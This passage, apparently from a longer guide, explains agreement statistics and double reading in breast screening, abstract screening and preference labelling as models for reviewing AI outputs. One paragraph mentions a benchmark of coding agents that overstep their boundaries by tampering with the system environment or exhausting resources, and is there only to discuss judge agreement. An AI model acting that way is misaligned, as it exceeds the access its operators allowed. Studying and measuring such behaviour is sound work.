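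In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017), three people classified 57 clinical trials, partly by whether the trial randomised individuals or whole communities. All three apparently agreed on 84% of the trials, yet kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88. The paper takes this as a reason to use AC1 in general. However, one evaluator never chose "community", while the others chose it four and six times, so all three never put the same trial in that category. The evaluators may well have been reliable, but the figures can't show that they could recognise a community trial. Kappa's 95% confidence interval ran from −1 to 1, reflecting how little evidence there was.

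Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, describe a dispute about Cohen's kappa. Gwet objects that it treats every verdict as random. Helena Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is hard to achieve on any measure when nearly all the items are alike. Kraemer's view seems more useful for reviewing AI outputs, because a reviewer's job is to find the few outputs that differ from the rest.

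The same problem arises with language-model judges. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their boundaries, Gemini-3-Flash as judge had a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on violations involving reading files. On two rare kinds of violation, tampering with the system environment and exhausting its resources, kappa was −0.01 and −0.02. The paper attributes these negative values largely to the kappa paradox. Because the violations were rare, a few disagreements could lower kappa sharply. But a kappa below zero also means that the judge and the annotators flagged the same cases less often than chance would predict, so the result is no evidence that the judge can spot these violations.

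*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its human validation sets are deliberately lopsided, and relies on observed agreement, PABAK and AC1 instead. In one set, the annotators initially agreed on 49 of 50 items. If all 49 agreements were on the same verdict, kappa would be exactly zero, and the set could not show whether the annotators recognise the other verdict. Omitting kappa avoids a misleading figure, but it can also hide this limitation from readers.

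Observed agreement alone can be just as misleading. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 language-model judges on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers, and found that agreement exceeded kappa by 38.6 percentage points on average. The judge with the highest kappa, 0.51, had 84.9% agreement, which implies that about 69% agreement would be expected by chance. The average gap was 23.7 points on a second benchmark and 10.2 on a third.

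Kappa can be well below percent agreement even when neither verdict dominates. With two equally common verdicts, 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.60. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, cites a study with 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59 to illustrate the effect of a dominant category, but a gap of that size can occur without one.

### More than two reviewers

Cohen's kappa compares two reviewers. For larger panels, a common extension is Fleiss' kappa, which averages agreement over all pairs but in its basic form needs the same number of verdicts on every item. *Krippendorff's alpha* is more flexible. It works with any number of reviewers, allows missing verdicts, and can treat a near miss on a rating scale as a smaller disagreement than a wide one. Its general form is

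alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement).

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) works through an example in which two people, Meg and Owen, label ten items as 0 or 1. They disagree on four, so observed disagreement is 0.4. Their 20 labels include 14 zeros and six ones. The chance that two labels drawn at random from those 20, without replacement, would differ is 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19), or about 0.442. Alpha is 1 − 0.4/0.442, which is about 0.10. Meg and Owen agreed on 60% of the items, only slightly more than the 56% expected if their labels were shuffled and paired at random.

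Another example has four observers, 12 items and seven missing labels. Alpha is 0.74 if the five categories are treated as names, 0.82 if they are treated as ranks and 0.85 if they are treated as evenly spaced numbers. The labels are the same in all three calculations, so an alpha for scored AI outputs means little without the type of scale used to calculate it.

For two reviewers and many items, alpha is almost the same as kappa. It is 0.62 for the English first screens, and rare flags lower it in the same way. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, add that alpha doesn't distinguish a reviewer who is consistently stricter than the rest from reviewers who differ at random. A single figure for a panel can also hide one poor reviewer among several good ones. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety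 Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) sensibly combines alpha for the panel, kappa for each pair of judges, and plain agreement, which it includes because safety labels are often lopsided.

### Where "substantial agreement" comes from

Papers often translate kappa into words, usually with the scale from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). A kappa below zero is "poor". From zero upwards, the label changes every 0.2, from "slight" through "fair", "moderate" and "substantial" to "almost perfect". A kappa of 0.62 is therefore just inside the "substantial" band, which ends at 0.80.

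Landis and Koch called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists sorted patients by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis. They did not base the boundaries on the consequences of disagreement. On this scale, the English readers' agreement at first screens is "substantial", although both readers recalled fewer than half of the women whom either recalled.

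The scale's labels also don't reflect how precisely a study has measured kappa. Moons and Vandervieren applied their own extension of Fleiss' kappa to an example in which three teachers marked six students' answers. The result was 0.69, which is "substantial" on the scale. When they repeatedly resampled the six students, only about 89% of the samples reached that level, and the highest label they could support with 95% confidence was "fair".

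Evaluations of AI judges still commonly use these labels. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three models' judgments with a human consensus on replies to users showing signs of psychosis. It reports "substantial" agreement for two models, with kappas of 0.75 and 0.68, and "moderate" agreement for the third, at 0.56. For individual criteria, such as whether a reply validates a delusion, kappa ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. The results for the weakest criteria would be more useful than the overall label in deciding whether to rely on such a judge.

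Geijer and colleagues warn that kappa values can't be compared reliably across studies, because they depend heavily on the mix of cases. The healthcare review's median kappa of 0.78 across ten studies therefore supports only limited conclusions. Applying kappa's verbal labels to AC1 is worse still, because two reviewers rating at random could then qualify as "almost perfect".

### Agreement is not accuracy

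Two reviewers who agree may both be wrong, and in the English data later diagnoses show how often that happened. Among the women at their first screen, 1,279 had a cancer that was found at that screen, before the next one or at the next one. The readers' original decisions about them were:

| | Second reader recalls | Second reader does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader recalls | 687 | 51 | 738 |
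| First reader does not | 80 | 461 | 541 |
| Total | 767 | 512 | 1,279 |

The readers agreed on 89.8% of these women, with a kappa of 0.79. But 461 of the 1,148 agreements were shared misses.

The first reader flagged 57.7% of the cancers and the second 60.0%. Both missed 36%, and at least one flagged 64%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed 0.423 × 0.400 = 16.9%, and at least one would have flagged 83%. The second reader flagged only 80 (15%) of the 541 cancers that the first had missed.

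The error correlation is the excess of shared misses, 0.360 − 0.169, divided by the product of the two readers' standard deviations, 0.242. The result is about 0.79, which gives an effective number of readers of about 1.1. Quinn and colleagues report neither figure, but both can be calculated from their counts.

These numbers probably make double reading look worse than it was. Of the 1,279 cancers, 387 were found only at the next routine screen, and some of those may not have been visible, or may not have existed, when the readers looked. If we make the extreme assumption that neither reader flagged any of the 387, leaving them out would lower the correlation to about 0.45 and raise the effective number to 1.4. A flag also did not always lead to a diagnosis at the same screen. At least one reader flagged 818 of the women, but the programme found only 720 cancers at that screen, so at least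 98 flagged women were diagnosed later.

Every woman in the table had cancer, so the readers could agree only by both being right or both being wrong. In such a group, kappa equals the error correlation when the two reviewers have equal miss rates, which is why both figures are 0.79 here. A high kappa within a group of known problems therefore means that the second reviewer is less likely to catch what the first one missed.

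On a mixed queue, kappa combines agreement about real problems with agreement about false ones. Only 687 of the 5,179 women whom both readers recalled at first screens turned out to have cancer. If the readers had kept their recall rates among women with and without cancer but made their errors independently, both would have recalled about 608 women without cancer, and kappa for the whole queue would have been about 0.04. They actually both recalled 4,492 women without cancer, and kappa was 0.62. Not all of these recalls were mistakes in the ordinary sense, because a harmless lump can look suspicious enough to need a test. But nearly all of the readers' "substantial" agreement came from making the same decisions about the same women for reasons other than whether they had cancer.

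Kappa is a poor target for a review team because training reviewers to follow the same shortcut would raise it, as would using two copies of one AI judge. Replacing one copy with an equally accurate judge that makes different mistakes would lower kappa but catch more problems when a flag from either judge is enough. Low agreement may also reflect reviewers' different values rather than mistakes.

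### What to report for AI outputs

The most useful thing to publish is a two-by-two table for each pair of reviewers, showing how many items both flagged, only the first flagged, only the second flagged, and neither flagged. Readers can calculate every two-reviewer figure in this section from those four counts, but they can't recover the counts from kappa alone.

Agreement on flags and agreement on non-flags should appear separately, as de Vet and colleagues recommend. If *a* is the number of items that both reviewers flagged, *d* the number that neither flagged, and *b* and *c* the numbers that only one of them flagged, then

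agreement on flags = 2a / (2a + b + c),

agreement on non-flags = 2d / (2d + b + c).

For the English first screens these are 65.1% and 96.5%. An average of the two would hide the difference.

The discordance rate, (b + c) divided by the total, is the share of items that would need an arbitrator if only disagreements went to arbitration. This makes it more useful than kappa for planning staff time. It was 6.4% at first screens and 2.8% at later ones.

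None of these figures shows whether the reviewers are right. Checking that requires a trusted answer for at least a sample of outputs. Harmful and sound outputs need separate tables, so that error correlation can be calculated separately for misses and false flags. The sample has to include outputs that both reviewers passed, because all shared misses are among them. Finding shared misses by random checks is slow. In the queue of 10,000 with an error correlation of 0.4, about ten harmful outputs would be among the more than 9,100 that both reviewers had passed, and a random check of 500 of those would find fewer than one on average. A faster way is to mix known harmful outputs into the reviewers' normal work and count how many both reviewers miss, provided that the planted outputs are as hard to recognise as the real ones.

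## What double reading has done in breast screening programmes

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) measured what a second reader adds by comparing the first reader's decisions with those of the pair. It covered 99,013 digital mammograms read by 13 radiologists in the southern Netherlands between July 2013 and January 2015. Two radiologists read each mammogram without knowing each other's decision, and the programme recalled every woman whom either one flagged.

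| | First reader | Both readers, either-flags | Added by the second reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 2,928 (3.0%) | 3,540 (3.6%) | 612 |
| Cancers found | 616 (6.2 per 1,000) | 698 (7.0 per 1,000) | 82 |
| False alarms | 2,312 | 2,842 | 530 |
| Positive predictive value | 21.0% | 19.7% | 13.4% |

The second reader raised the number of cancers found by 13%. This took 7.5 extra recalls for each extra cancer, compared with 4.8 recalls per cancer for the first reader. Of the extra recalls, 31% led to a biopsy, compared with 40% of the first reader's recalls.

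The women had 866 known cancers, including interval cancers and a few cases that a mammographer had marked but both radiologists had passed. The first reader missed 250, and the second reader caught 82 of those, or 33%. If second readers were as sensitive as first readers (71%) and their errors were independent, they would have caught about 178. The formula for shared misses gives an error correlation of about 0.54, which makes the two readers equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones. This correlation is close to the 0.45 calculated earlier for English first screens when cancers found only at the next round are left out, as they are here.

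### Arbitration in the English programme

*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, 2018) analysed a year of routine data on 805,206 women at 33 centres in England, where disagreements between readers go to arbitration. The first reader flagged 4.76% of the women, and at least one reader flagged 6.19%. After arbitration the programme recalled 4.08%, fewer than the first reader alone would have recalled.

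The programme found 7,055 cancers, or 8.8 per 1,000 women. The second reader alone had flagged 627 of them, and without those the rate would have been 8.0 per 1,000. These 627 cancers tended to be less advanced than the others. About 31% were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which the abnormal cells are still confined to a milk duct, compared with 22% of the rest. The invasive cancers among them were smaller (an average of 14.2 mm, compared with 16.7 mm), had spread to fewer lymph nodes and were more often low-grade, which usually means slower growth.

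Double reading with arbitration in England found at most 627 more cancers, or almost 10% more, than the first readers would have found alone. This is an upper limit because some women whom only the first reader flagged had cancer but were not recalled after arbitration. A single-reader programme would have recalled them.

In data that Quinn and colleagues drew from the same trial, first readers flagged 3,513 women who had a cancer diagnosis by the end of the next screen. With two readers and arbitration, the programme found 3,539 cancers at the original screen. If all those first-reader flags had led to an immediate diagnosis, the second reader and the arbitrator together would have added only 26 cancers, less than 1%.

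The real gain was probably larger, because some of the women the first reader flagged may have come back for tests and been wrongly cleared, and others may have developed cancer only after the screen. The fall in recalls is much easier to establish. In Quinn and colleagues' data, first readers flagged 20,563 women and the programme recalled 15,979, or 22% fewer. Arbitration may have shifted much of the second reader's contribution from finding extra cancers to reducing false alarms.

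### Why the recall rate rises in one programme and falls in another

Let *B* be the number of women whom both readers flag, *F* the number whom only the first flags and *S* the number whom only the second flags. A lone first reader recalls B + F women. Under either-flags the total is B + F + S, which can never be lower. If an arbitrator upholds a share *u* of the disagreements, the total is B + u(F + S). This is lower than the lone reader's total whenever

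u < F / (F + S).

When two readers flag equally often, double reading with arbitration has a lower recall rate than a single reader if the arbitrator upholds fewer than half of the disputed flags.

In the counts given earlier for English first screens, the first reader had flagged 56% of the disputed women, so the threshold was 56%. The programme recalled 6,491 women. If they included all 5,179 women whom both readers had flagged, arbitration recalled 1,312 of the 5,542 disputed women, or 24%. The true share may be higher, because some centres also arbitrated cases that both readers had flagged. The same calculation gives 23% for later screens.

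Consensus does not always have this effect. In the earlier Dutch series by Duijm and colleagues, *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, either radiologist could still insist on a recall after the discussion. The radiologists dropped only 25 of the 1,473 women that at least one had flagged, so they recalled 10% more women than the first reader alone would have. By dropping those 25, they also missed two of the 530 cancers that either-flags would have found.

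Norwegian consensus meetings dismissed far more cases. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* covers 487,118 women. At least one radiologist gave a suspicious score to about 10% of them. The meetings dismissed 75% of the cases that one radiologist had flagged and 23% of those that both had flagged, which left a recall rate of 4.1%. A score of "probably benign" was enough to send a case to a meeting, so many of those flags were closer to a request for a second look than to a vote for recall.

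These dismissals were mostly right. At least 394 of the 30,242 dismissed women later had a cancer diagnosis, 117 of them before the next screen (interval cancers). Recalling all the dismissed women would have meant about 77 recalls for each of the 394 cancers, even on the generous assumption that tests could already have found every one. When the meetings recalled women after a disagreement, there was one cancer for every 13 recalls. However, the odds of an interval cancer were more than twice as high for dismissed women as for women whom both readers had passed. The interval cancers in dismissed women had a median diameter of 20 mm, and 42% of those with known lymph-node status had spread to the nodes. For invasive cancers found when the meetings recalled women after a disagreement, the figures were 11 mm and 16%.

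### What the systematic reviews found

The first major review of double reading, *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of double reading of mammograms in breast cancer screening* (Dinnes, Moss and colleagues, 2001), found only ten cohort studies with usable data. Double reading detected 3 to 11 more cancers per 10,000 women screened, and its effect on the recall rate depended on how the programme handled disagreements between readers. The later digital series are within that range, with the second reader adding 8.3 cancers per 10,000 in Coolen and colleagues' study and at most 7.8 in the English cohort.

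Taylor and Potts (2008), in *Computer aids and human second reading as interventions in screening mammography*, pooled 17 comparisons of double and single reading. Overall, double reading raised both detection and recall. In the studies that used arbitration, it raised the odds of detecting a cancer by 2% to 15% and lowered the odds of recall by 4% to 8% (95% confidence intervals). The interval for recall looks too narrow, because the effect on recall varied considerably between studies.

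The European Commission guideline compares double reading, with consensus or arbitration, with single reading. Its estimates per 100,000 mammograms are:

| | Single reading | Double reading | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 460 | 497 | 1.08 (1.03 to 1.14) |
| Interval cancers | 220 | 172 | 0.78 (0.64 to 0.95) |
| Women recalled | 6,030 | 6,512 | 1.08 (0.99 to 1.18) |
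| False positives | 5,540 | 5,983 | 1.08 (0.98 to 1.19) |

The rows come from different sets of studies, so dividing the extra recalls by the extra cancers would not give a reliable figure for recalls per additional cancer detected. The guideline is also inconsistent about false positives. The table above shows about four more per 1,000 women with double reading, but the guideline's table of test accuracy shows ten fewer. A footnote to the accuracy table gives pooled rates of 46.1 and 47.0 per 1,000, which are practically the same. The pooled studies used different rules for resolving disagreements, so their average can't show whether a particular form of double reading will raise or lower false positives.

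The guideline panel recommended double reading only conditionally. Ten of its 20 voting members called the benefits small, nine called them moderate and one abstained. The panel noted that a second reader helps more where readers have little experience. This is plausible for reviewers of AI outputs too, although two inexperienced reviewers may also be more likely to miss the same errors. The one study of digital mammograms, from Spain, found no clear gain in detection. Coolen and colleagues suggest that its result may differ from theirs because it was smaller and used consensus and arbitration.

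### Consensus or a third reader

For decades, programmes have settled disagreements between readers through either an independent third reader or a group discussion, but hardly anyone has compared the two methods. *Review of the evidence on the use of arbitration or consensus* (Hackney, Szczepura and colleagues, 2017) covers 26 studies selected from 601 publications, none of which compared the accuracy of the two methods on the same disagreements. Only 12 had information on interval cancers, and some ended before a full screening interval had passed, too early to know how many cancers readers had dismissed under either method.

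The studies use the word "arbitration" inconsistently. In some it means a decision by one person, in others a decision by a panel, and others use the term "consensus-based arbitration". According to *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, 13 of the 46 centres in the trial underlying the English cohort used a third reader and 33 used group consensus, but both were called arbitration. The fall in recalls at English centres was therefore measured across a mixture of the two methods.

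The closest comparisons of consensus and arbitration in Hackney and colleagues' review gave conflicting results. In a Dutch experiment on test cases, readers referred 74% of cases when they decided by consensus and 53% when an arbitrator decided. A 1998 British study of programmes with different policies found that those using consensus recalled fewer women. At repeat screens, the British programmes with arbitration also found more small invasive cancers, 1.18 times the expected number compared with 1.00 times under consensus. The programmes may have differed in many other ways, and the decisions in the Dutch experiment had no consequences for patients. The European guideline reported no difference in accuracy between the two methods, but with so few studies, a difference could easily have been missed.

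Some British centres prefer group discussion because they expect a group to miss fewer cancers. Hackney and colleagues found no evidence for this, and warn that one dominant person can decide the outcome. Group discussion does let readers learn from one another's cases, which isn't possible when a third reader works alone.

The effect of a third reader alone is better documented. Hackney and colleagues describe a Dutch study of 84,927 mammograms in which the programme recalled every woman on whom the readers disagreed. A third radiologist later judged those cases without knowing how they had turned out. Because these women had already been tested, the researchers knew which of the radiologist's dismissals would have been mistakes.

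| Rule, with blinded readers | Recall rate | Cancers found per 1,000 | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either-flags | 3.4% | 7.5 | 83.2% |
| Third reader decides all disagreements | 2.2% | 6.8 | 76.0% |
| Third reader decides only unclear findings | 2.8% | 7.3 | 81.2% |

Arbitrating every disagreement would have avoided about 17 recalls for each cancer missed. In the last row, the third radiologist judged only disagreements where the flag was for an unclear finding that needed more images, and more suspicious findings led straight to a recall. That would have avoided about 30 recalls per missed cancer, though this figure is rough because of rounding. The third radiologist knew that the verdicts would not affect anyone's care, and might have recalled more women in real practice. A team that reviews AI outputs could do the same by asking reviewers how serious or how certain each flag is and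 sending only the doubtful ones to an arbitrator.

### From one reader to four

The best series on adding more than one reader is the Dutch study by Duijm and colleagues, which covered 106,093 film mammograms taken between 2003 and 2006. Two radiographers, the staff who take the images, first recorded a joint verdict on each mammogram. Two radiologists then read it without knowing that verdict. The researchers, who call a recall a referral, followed the women for two years and counted 770 cancers, which let them work out what several smaller teams would have found.

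| Readers | Who is referred | Referrals | Cancers found | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | Anyone the radiologist flags | 1,315 (1.24%) | 492 | 63.9% |
| Two radiologists | Anyone both flag, or one still wants referred after discussion | 1,448 (1.36%) | 528 | 68.6% |
| Two radiologists, then a review of the radiographers' flags | As above, plus radiographers' flags that a radiologist upholds | 1,570 (1.48%) | 564 | 73.2% |
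| One radiologist and two radiographers | Anyone the radiologist or the radiographers flag | 2,076 (1.96%) | 579 | 75.2% |
| Two radiologists and two radiographers | The radiologists' referrals, plus everyone the radiographers flag | 2,161 (2.04%) | 592 | 76.9% |

The programme actually used the arrangement in the middle row. The last two rows are partly hypothetical, because they count cancers that surfaced later where the radiographers had marked an abnormality. Dividing the extra referrals by the extra cancers gives the price of each change:

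| Change | Extra referrals | Extra cancers | Referrals per extra cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist to two | 133 | 36 | 3.7 |
| Two radiologists to one radiologist and two radiographers | 628 | 51 | 12.3 |
| One radiologist and two radiographers to two of each | 85 | 13 | 6.5 |
| Two radiologists to two with a review of the radiographers' flags | 122 | 36 | 3.4 |
| Reviewing the radiographers' flags to referring all of them | 591 | 28 | 21.1 |

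Much of the jump in cost in the second row comes from a change in the referral rule. That row replaces a radiologist with two radiographers, and every flag from the radiographers leads to a referral, whereas two radiologists discuss their disagreements. The first three rows therefore don't show how adding a third or fourth reader affects cost on its own.

The last two rows keep the readers the same and change only what happens to the radiographers' flags. The radiographers alone flagged 713 women, 64 of whom had cancer. When two radiologists reviewed these cases, they kept 122 referrals, which included 36 of the cancers. The review removed 83% of the referrals but lost 44% of the cancers. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how many false alarms a programme will accept to avoid one missed cancer. The rejected flags would have led to 21 referrals per cancer found, compared with 3.4 for the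 flags the radiologists kept. But the Dutch referral rate was so low that referring every flagged woman would still have meant recalling only about 2% of women.

A joint verdict from two reviewers also differs from two separate votes. The radiographers recorded only what they had agreed on, so three or four people took part but only two or three verdicts were tested. We can't tell from the series what one radiographer would have added, or how many useful flags the pair talked each other out of.

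### Who the second reader is

In Duijm and colleagues' series, the benefit of a second reading depended heavily on who did it. Two specialists in breast imaging did only 22% of the second readings but found 25 of the 37 cancers that the second radiologist added. They added about 1.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, roughly seven times the 0.15 per 1,000 that the other six radiologists together added.

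Nobody would have predicted this from the specialists' results as first readers. Their sensitivities were 69.5% and 66.1%, not far above the average of 63.9%, and a radiologist without their specialist role had the highest, at 75.0%. Duijm and colleagues have no explanation. Other second readers may have relied more on the first reader's opinion, which they could see but were supposed to ignore. The numbers are small, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

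First readers' sensitivity ranged from 51.5% to 75.0%. This spread of 23.5 percentage points is much wider than the 13 points gained by using the full team of four radiologists instead of one. Some of the spread is due to chance differences in which women each radiologist saw, and the more sensitive radiologists tended to refer more women. Even so, pairing the weakest radiologist with an average second reader might do no better than having the best radiologist read alone. Teams reviewing AI outputs should measure individual reviewers before paying for more of them, and should measure what each one adds as a second reviewer separately from overall sensitivity.

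### What the extra catches are worth

None of the Dutch and English cohorts assigned women at random to one reader or two. The researchers used the first reader's decisions to represent single reading, which could mislead in two ways. The order of the readers was not random either. In Duijm and colleagues' series, one radiologist read first for 41% of the mammograms they judged and another for 61%. If weaker readers go first more often, the second reader seems to add more. The first reader also knows that someone else will read the same mammograms. Coolen and colleagues acknowledge that their radiologists might have read differently without a second reader. A reader working alone might take more care or flag more borderline cases, and in either case a second reader could add less than these cohorts suggest.

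The cohorts also count cancers found, but screening is meant to prevent deaths. The European guideline found no estimate of how double reading affects deaths from breast cancer. *Patient Outcomes from Second Film-readers and Test Threshold Relaxation in Breast Screening*, an observational study registered by the University of Warwick, links the screening records of about 13 million English women from 1988 to 2016 to cancer and death records, and compares outcomes under one and two readers. The registration lists the study as completed. Treatment and imaging also changed over those years, so it will be hard to separate their effects from that of a second reader.

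Finding more cancers could do harm if some of them would never have caused symptoms. Doctors call this *overdiagnosis*, and a woman with such a cancer may have surgery or other treatment she doesn't need. The cancers that only second readers find might be overdiagnosed, because they are smaller, more often DCIS and more often low grade. But dangerous cancers caught early have the same features, so these features can't show whether a cancer was overdiagnosed.

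The Dutch data suggest that the second reader's extra finds were not all harmless. In Coolen and colleagues' study, aggressive tumours (high-grade DCIS or invasive cancer of the highest grade) made up about 19% of the cancers found by each reader, or 16 of the second reader's 82 additional cancers and 115 of the first reader's 616. However, 59% of the second reader's additional invasive cancers were of the lowest grade, compared with 40% of the first reader's.

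Overdiagnosis also distorts sensitivity. A cancer that would otherwise never have been detected enters the total only if a reader finds it, and if only the second reader does, it counts as a miss by the first. Extra readers can therefore lower the measured sensitivity of single reading by finding cancers that did not need to be found. A fall in interval cancers would be better evidence of benefit, because most of those cancers come to light through symptoms. The guideline's estimate of 22% fewer interval cancers is encouraging, but it rests on three cohorts. In one of them, Duijm and colleagues' series, every woman had at least two readers, so the number of interval cancers under single reading is inferred from the first reader's decisions.

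Reviewers of AI outputs face a similar problem when a second reviewer's extra catches are mostly technical breaches that would not have hurt anyone. To check for this, a team can have someone grade the severity of each confirmed problem without knowing which reviewer found it, then compare the grades of the second reviewer's extra catches with the grades of the first reviewer's catches.

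## What happens when several people label the same text

AI outputs are mostly text, and the closest well-measured task to reviewing them is sorting research abstracts for a *systematic review*, a study that gathers all the research on one question. A database search may return thousands of abstracts, only a handful of them relevant. Reviewers include or exclude each abstract, and someone then reads the full paper for every one included. Including an abstract is therefore like flagging an output, and wrongly excluding one is a miss. The list of studies in the finished review is a rough answer key.

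### One or two people screening abstracts

*Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* (Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial on Cochrane Crowd, a website where volunteers help to sort medical research. After a training exercise, 280 volunteers each received 100 abstracts on either a drug topic or a public health topic. They made 24,942 decisions about 2,000 abstracts, or about 12 per abstract. The researchers compared these with the decisions in two published reviews.

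| | One reviewer (95% confidence interval) | Two reviewers (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 86.6% (80.6 to 91.2) | 97.5% (95.1 to 98.8) |
| Specificity | 79.2% (77.4 to 80.9) | 68.7% (66.4 to 71.0) |

The trial randomly assigned volunteers to topics, not to working alone or in pairs, so the two-reviewer figures presumably come from combining decisions that people made separately. The figures are consistent with counting an item as flagged if either reviewer flags it.

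If that was the rule, the correlation between reviewers' misses was only about 0.06. Pairs missed 2.5% of the relevant studies, compared with the 1.8% expected if their misses were independent. The upper end of the confidence interval for pairs corresponds to a correlation of about 0.27, still well below the 0.54 in the Dutch screening data. Many of the volunteers' misses were probably slips of attention, which a second person is unlikely to repeat, whereas a faint tumour is hard for every reader to see. Wrong inclusions had a higher correlation, about 0.36, perhaps because some irrelevant abstracts look relevant to almost everyone.

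In a search that returns 1,000 abstracts, 20 of them relevant, one such reviewer would find about 17 relevant studies and wrongly include 204 others. Two reviewers would find 19 or 20 and wrongly include 307. The second reviewer therefore adds about 47 papers to read for each extra relevant study found. This ratio is far worse than in breast screening, but a wrong inclusion only adds some reading time.

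A second reviewer helps less when the first is experienced. In 2019 Waffenschmidt et al. reviewed four evaluations covering 23 single screenings. The median share of missed studies was 3% for the six experienced reviewers and 13% for the three with less experience. One screening by a less experienced reviewer missed 58%. Missed studies don't always change a review's conclusions. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* cites one earlier study in which single screening left a review's conclusions unchanged and another in which three of six single screenings changed the conclusions substantially.

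### A language model as the second screener

In *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues (2025) repeated the searches for 23 medical reviews and had language models screen the resulting 119,695 abstracts. The reviews had included 271 of these. OpenAI's GPT-4o found 90.4% of the 271, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 found 82.3%. When an abstract was kept if either model flagged it, the two together found 93.7%.

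These percentages correspond to 245, 223 and 254 studies, so Claude caught only nine of the 26 that GPT-4o missed. Both models missed the other 17, compared with about five expected if their errors were independent. The error correlation is 0.41, even though different companies built the models. Both models date from 2024 and newer ones are much stronger, so the miss rates are out of date. A more accurate pair could still share most of its remaining misses.

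The study also paired models with people, on a smaller set of 800 abstracts. Three researchers working alone each found between 72% and 78% of the relevant studies, while six human-AI pairs found all of them. So did the older model GPT-3.5 by itself when instructed to lean heavily towards inclusion, but it correctly excluded only 39% of the irrelevant studies. The most precise of the six pairs combined that model with a researcher. Its positive predictive value was 45.8%, the same as the model's own, so the researcher's inclusions had added practically nothing.

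Kuang, Mendes Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing the Integration of AI in a Complex Systematic Literature Review*, report 98% sensitivity and 93% specificity for a person and a GPT-4 system screening 862 abstracts together. The AI system alone had a specificity of about 79%. If every abstract flagged by either the person or the AI had been kept, the pair's specificity could have been no higher than that, so someone must have settled the disagreements, and part of the pair's accuracy came from that step. The answer key was the verdict of two human reviewers. The person-AI pair differed from it on about 51 abstracts, and the answer key was wrong on 18 of those.

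The results of such pairings vary. *Human, AI, or Both?* (2026) found lower sensitivity with AI-assisted screening than with two people.

A language model can also settle disagreements. In *Using a large language model as a third reviewer* (Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues, 2026), two people and GPT-5 judged 251 full papers on three topics in orthopaedics. The two people disagreed on seven, and GPT-5's verdict matched a senior reviewer's final decision on all seven. Seven cases are too few to establish how reliable it is as an arbitrator. The senior reviewer also didn't check papers on which both people and the model agreed, so the study could not detect a mistake all three had made.

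### Preference labels and reward models

People also label text to train AI systems, often with no answer key to check the labels against. To make a chatbot more helpful, a developer has it write two answers to the same request and asks a person which is better. The developer uses thousands of these choices to train a *reward model*, a second AI system that scores an answer to a given request, and then trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

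The usual method assumes that the chance of a labeller preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Training adjusts the scores until the labellers' choices are as probable as possible. If three-quarters of labellers prefer A, the best-fitting difference between the two scores is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. If the developer records only the majority vote, the three-to-one split looks unanimous, and training pushes the scores further apart than the labellers' opinions justify.

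Labellers often disagree. In their 2022 paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues reported that their labellers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. Zheng and colleagues (2023) found that people comparing chatbot answers in MT-Bench agreed 81% of the time, excluding ties. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time.

An agreement rate of 72.6% can arise in different ways. If every comparison has a right answer and labellers err independently, each is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of three would be right 93% of the time. But the rate would be the same if everyone agreed on 45% of comparisons and the other 55% were toss-ups. In that case, a majority vote would only make the toss-ups look like confident labels.

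### Several labels per item or more items

With a budget of 3,000 labels, a developer can label 3,000 items once or 1,000 items three times. If labellers are right 84% of the time, about 16% of the labels in the larger dataset will be wrong, compared with 7% in the smaller one, where each item's label is decided by majority vote.

Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis found in *Get Another Label?* (2008) that repeated labelling doesn't always help, but can be worthwhile when labels are noisy, especially if the items cost money. For example, if producing an item costs ten times as much as labelling it, getting three labels instead of one raises the cost per item by only 18%, from 11 units to 13. They also found that giving extra labels to the uncertain items works better than giving every item the same number.

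Newer results differ on whether to collect several labels per item, largely because the studies have different goals. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tested how well a few people's labels for the emotion in a piece of dialogue predict the labels of a larger panel. In three datasets, a second extra label on the same item improved the prediction only 32% to 38% as much as the first. In all 15 comparisons with a fixed budget, spreading labels across items worked better than concentrating them on fewer items, and the difference was significant in 14. The same reasoning favours single labels for a reward model that learns from many similar comparisons. If a quarter of labellers prefer the less popular kind of answer, about a quarter of the single labels will be for that kind, so the data as a whole will still reflect the spread of opinion.

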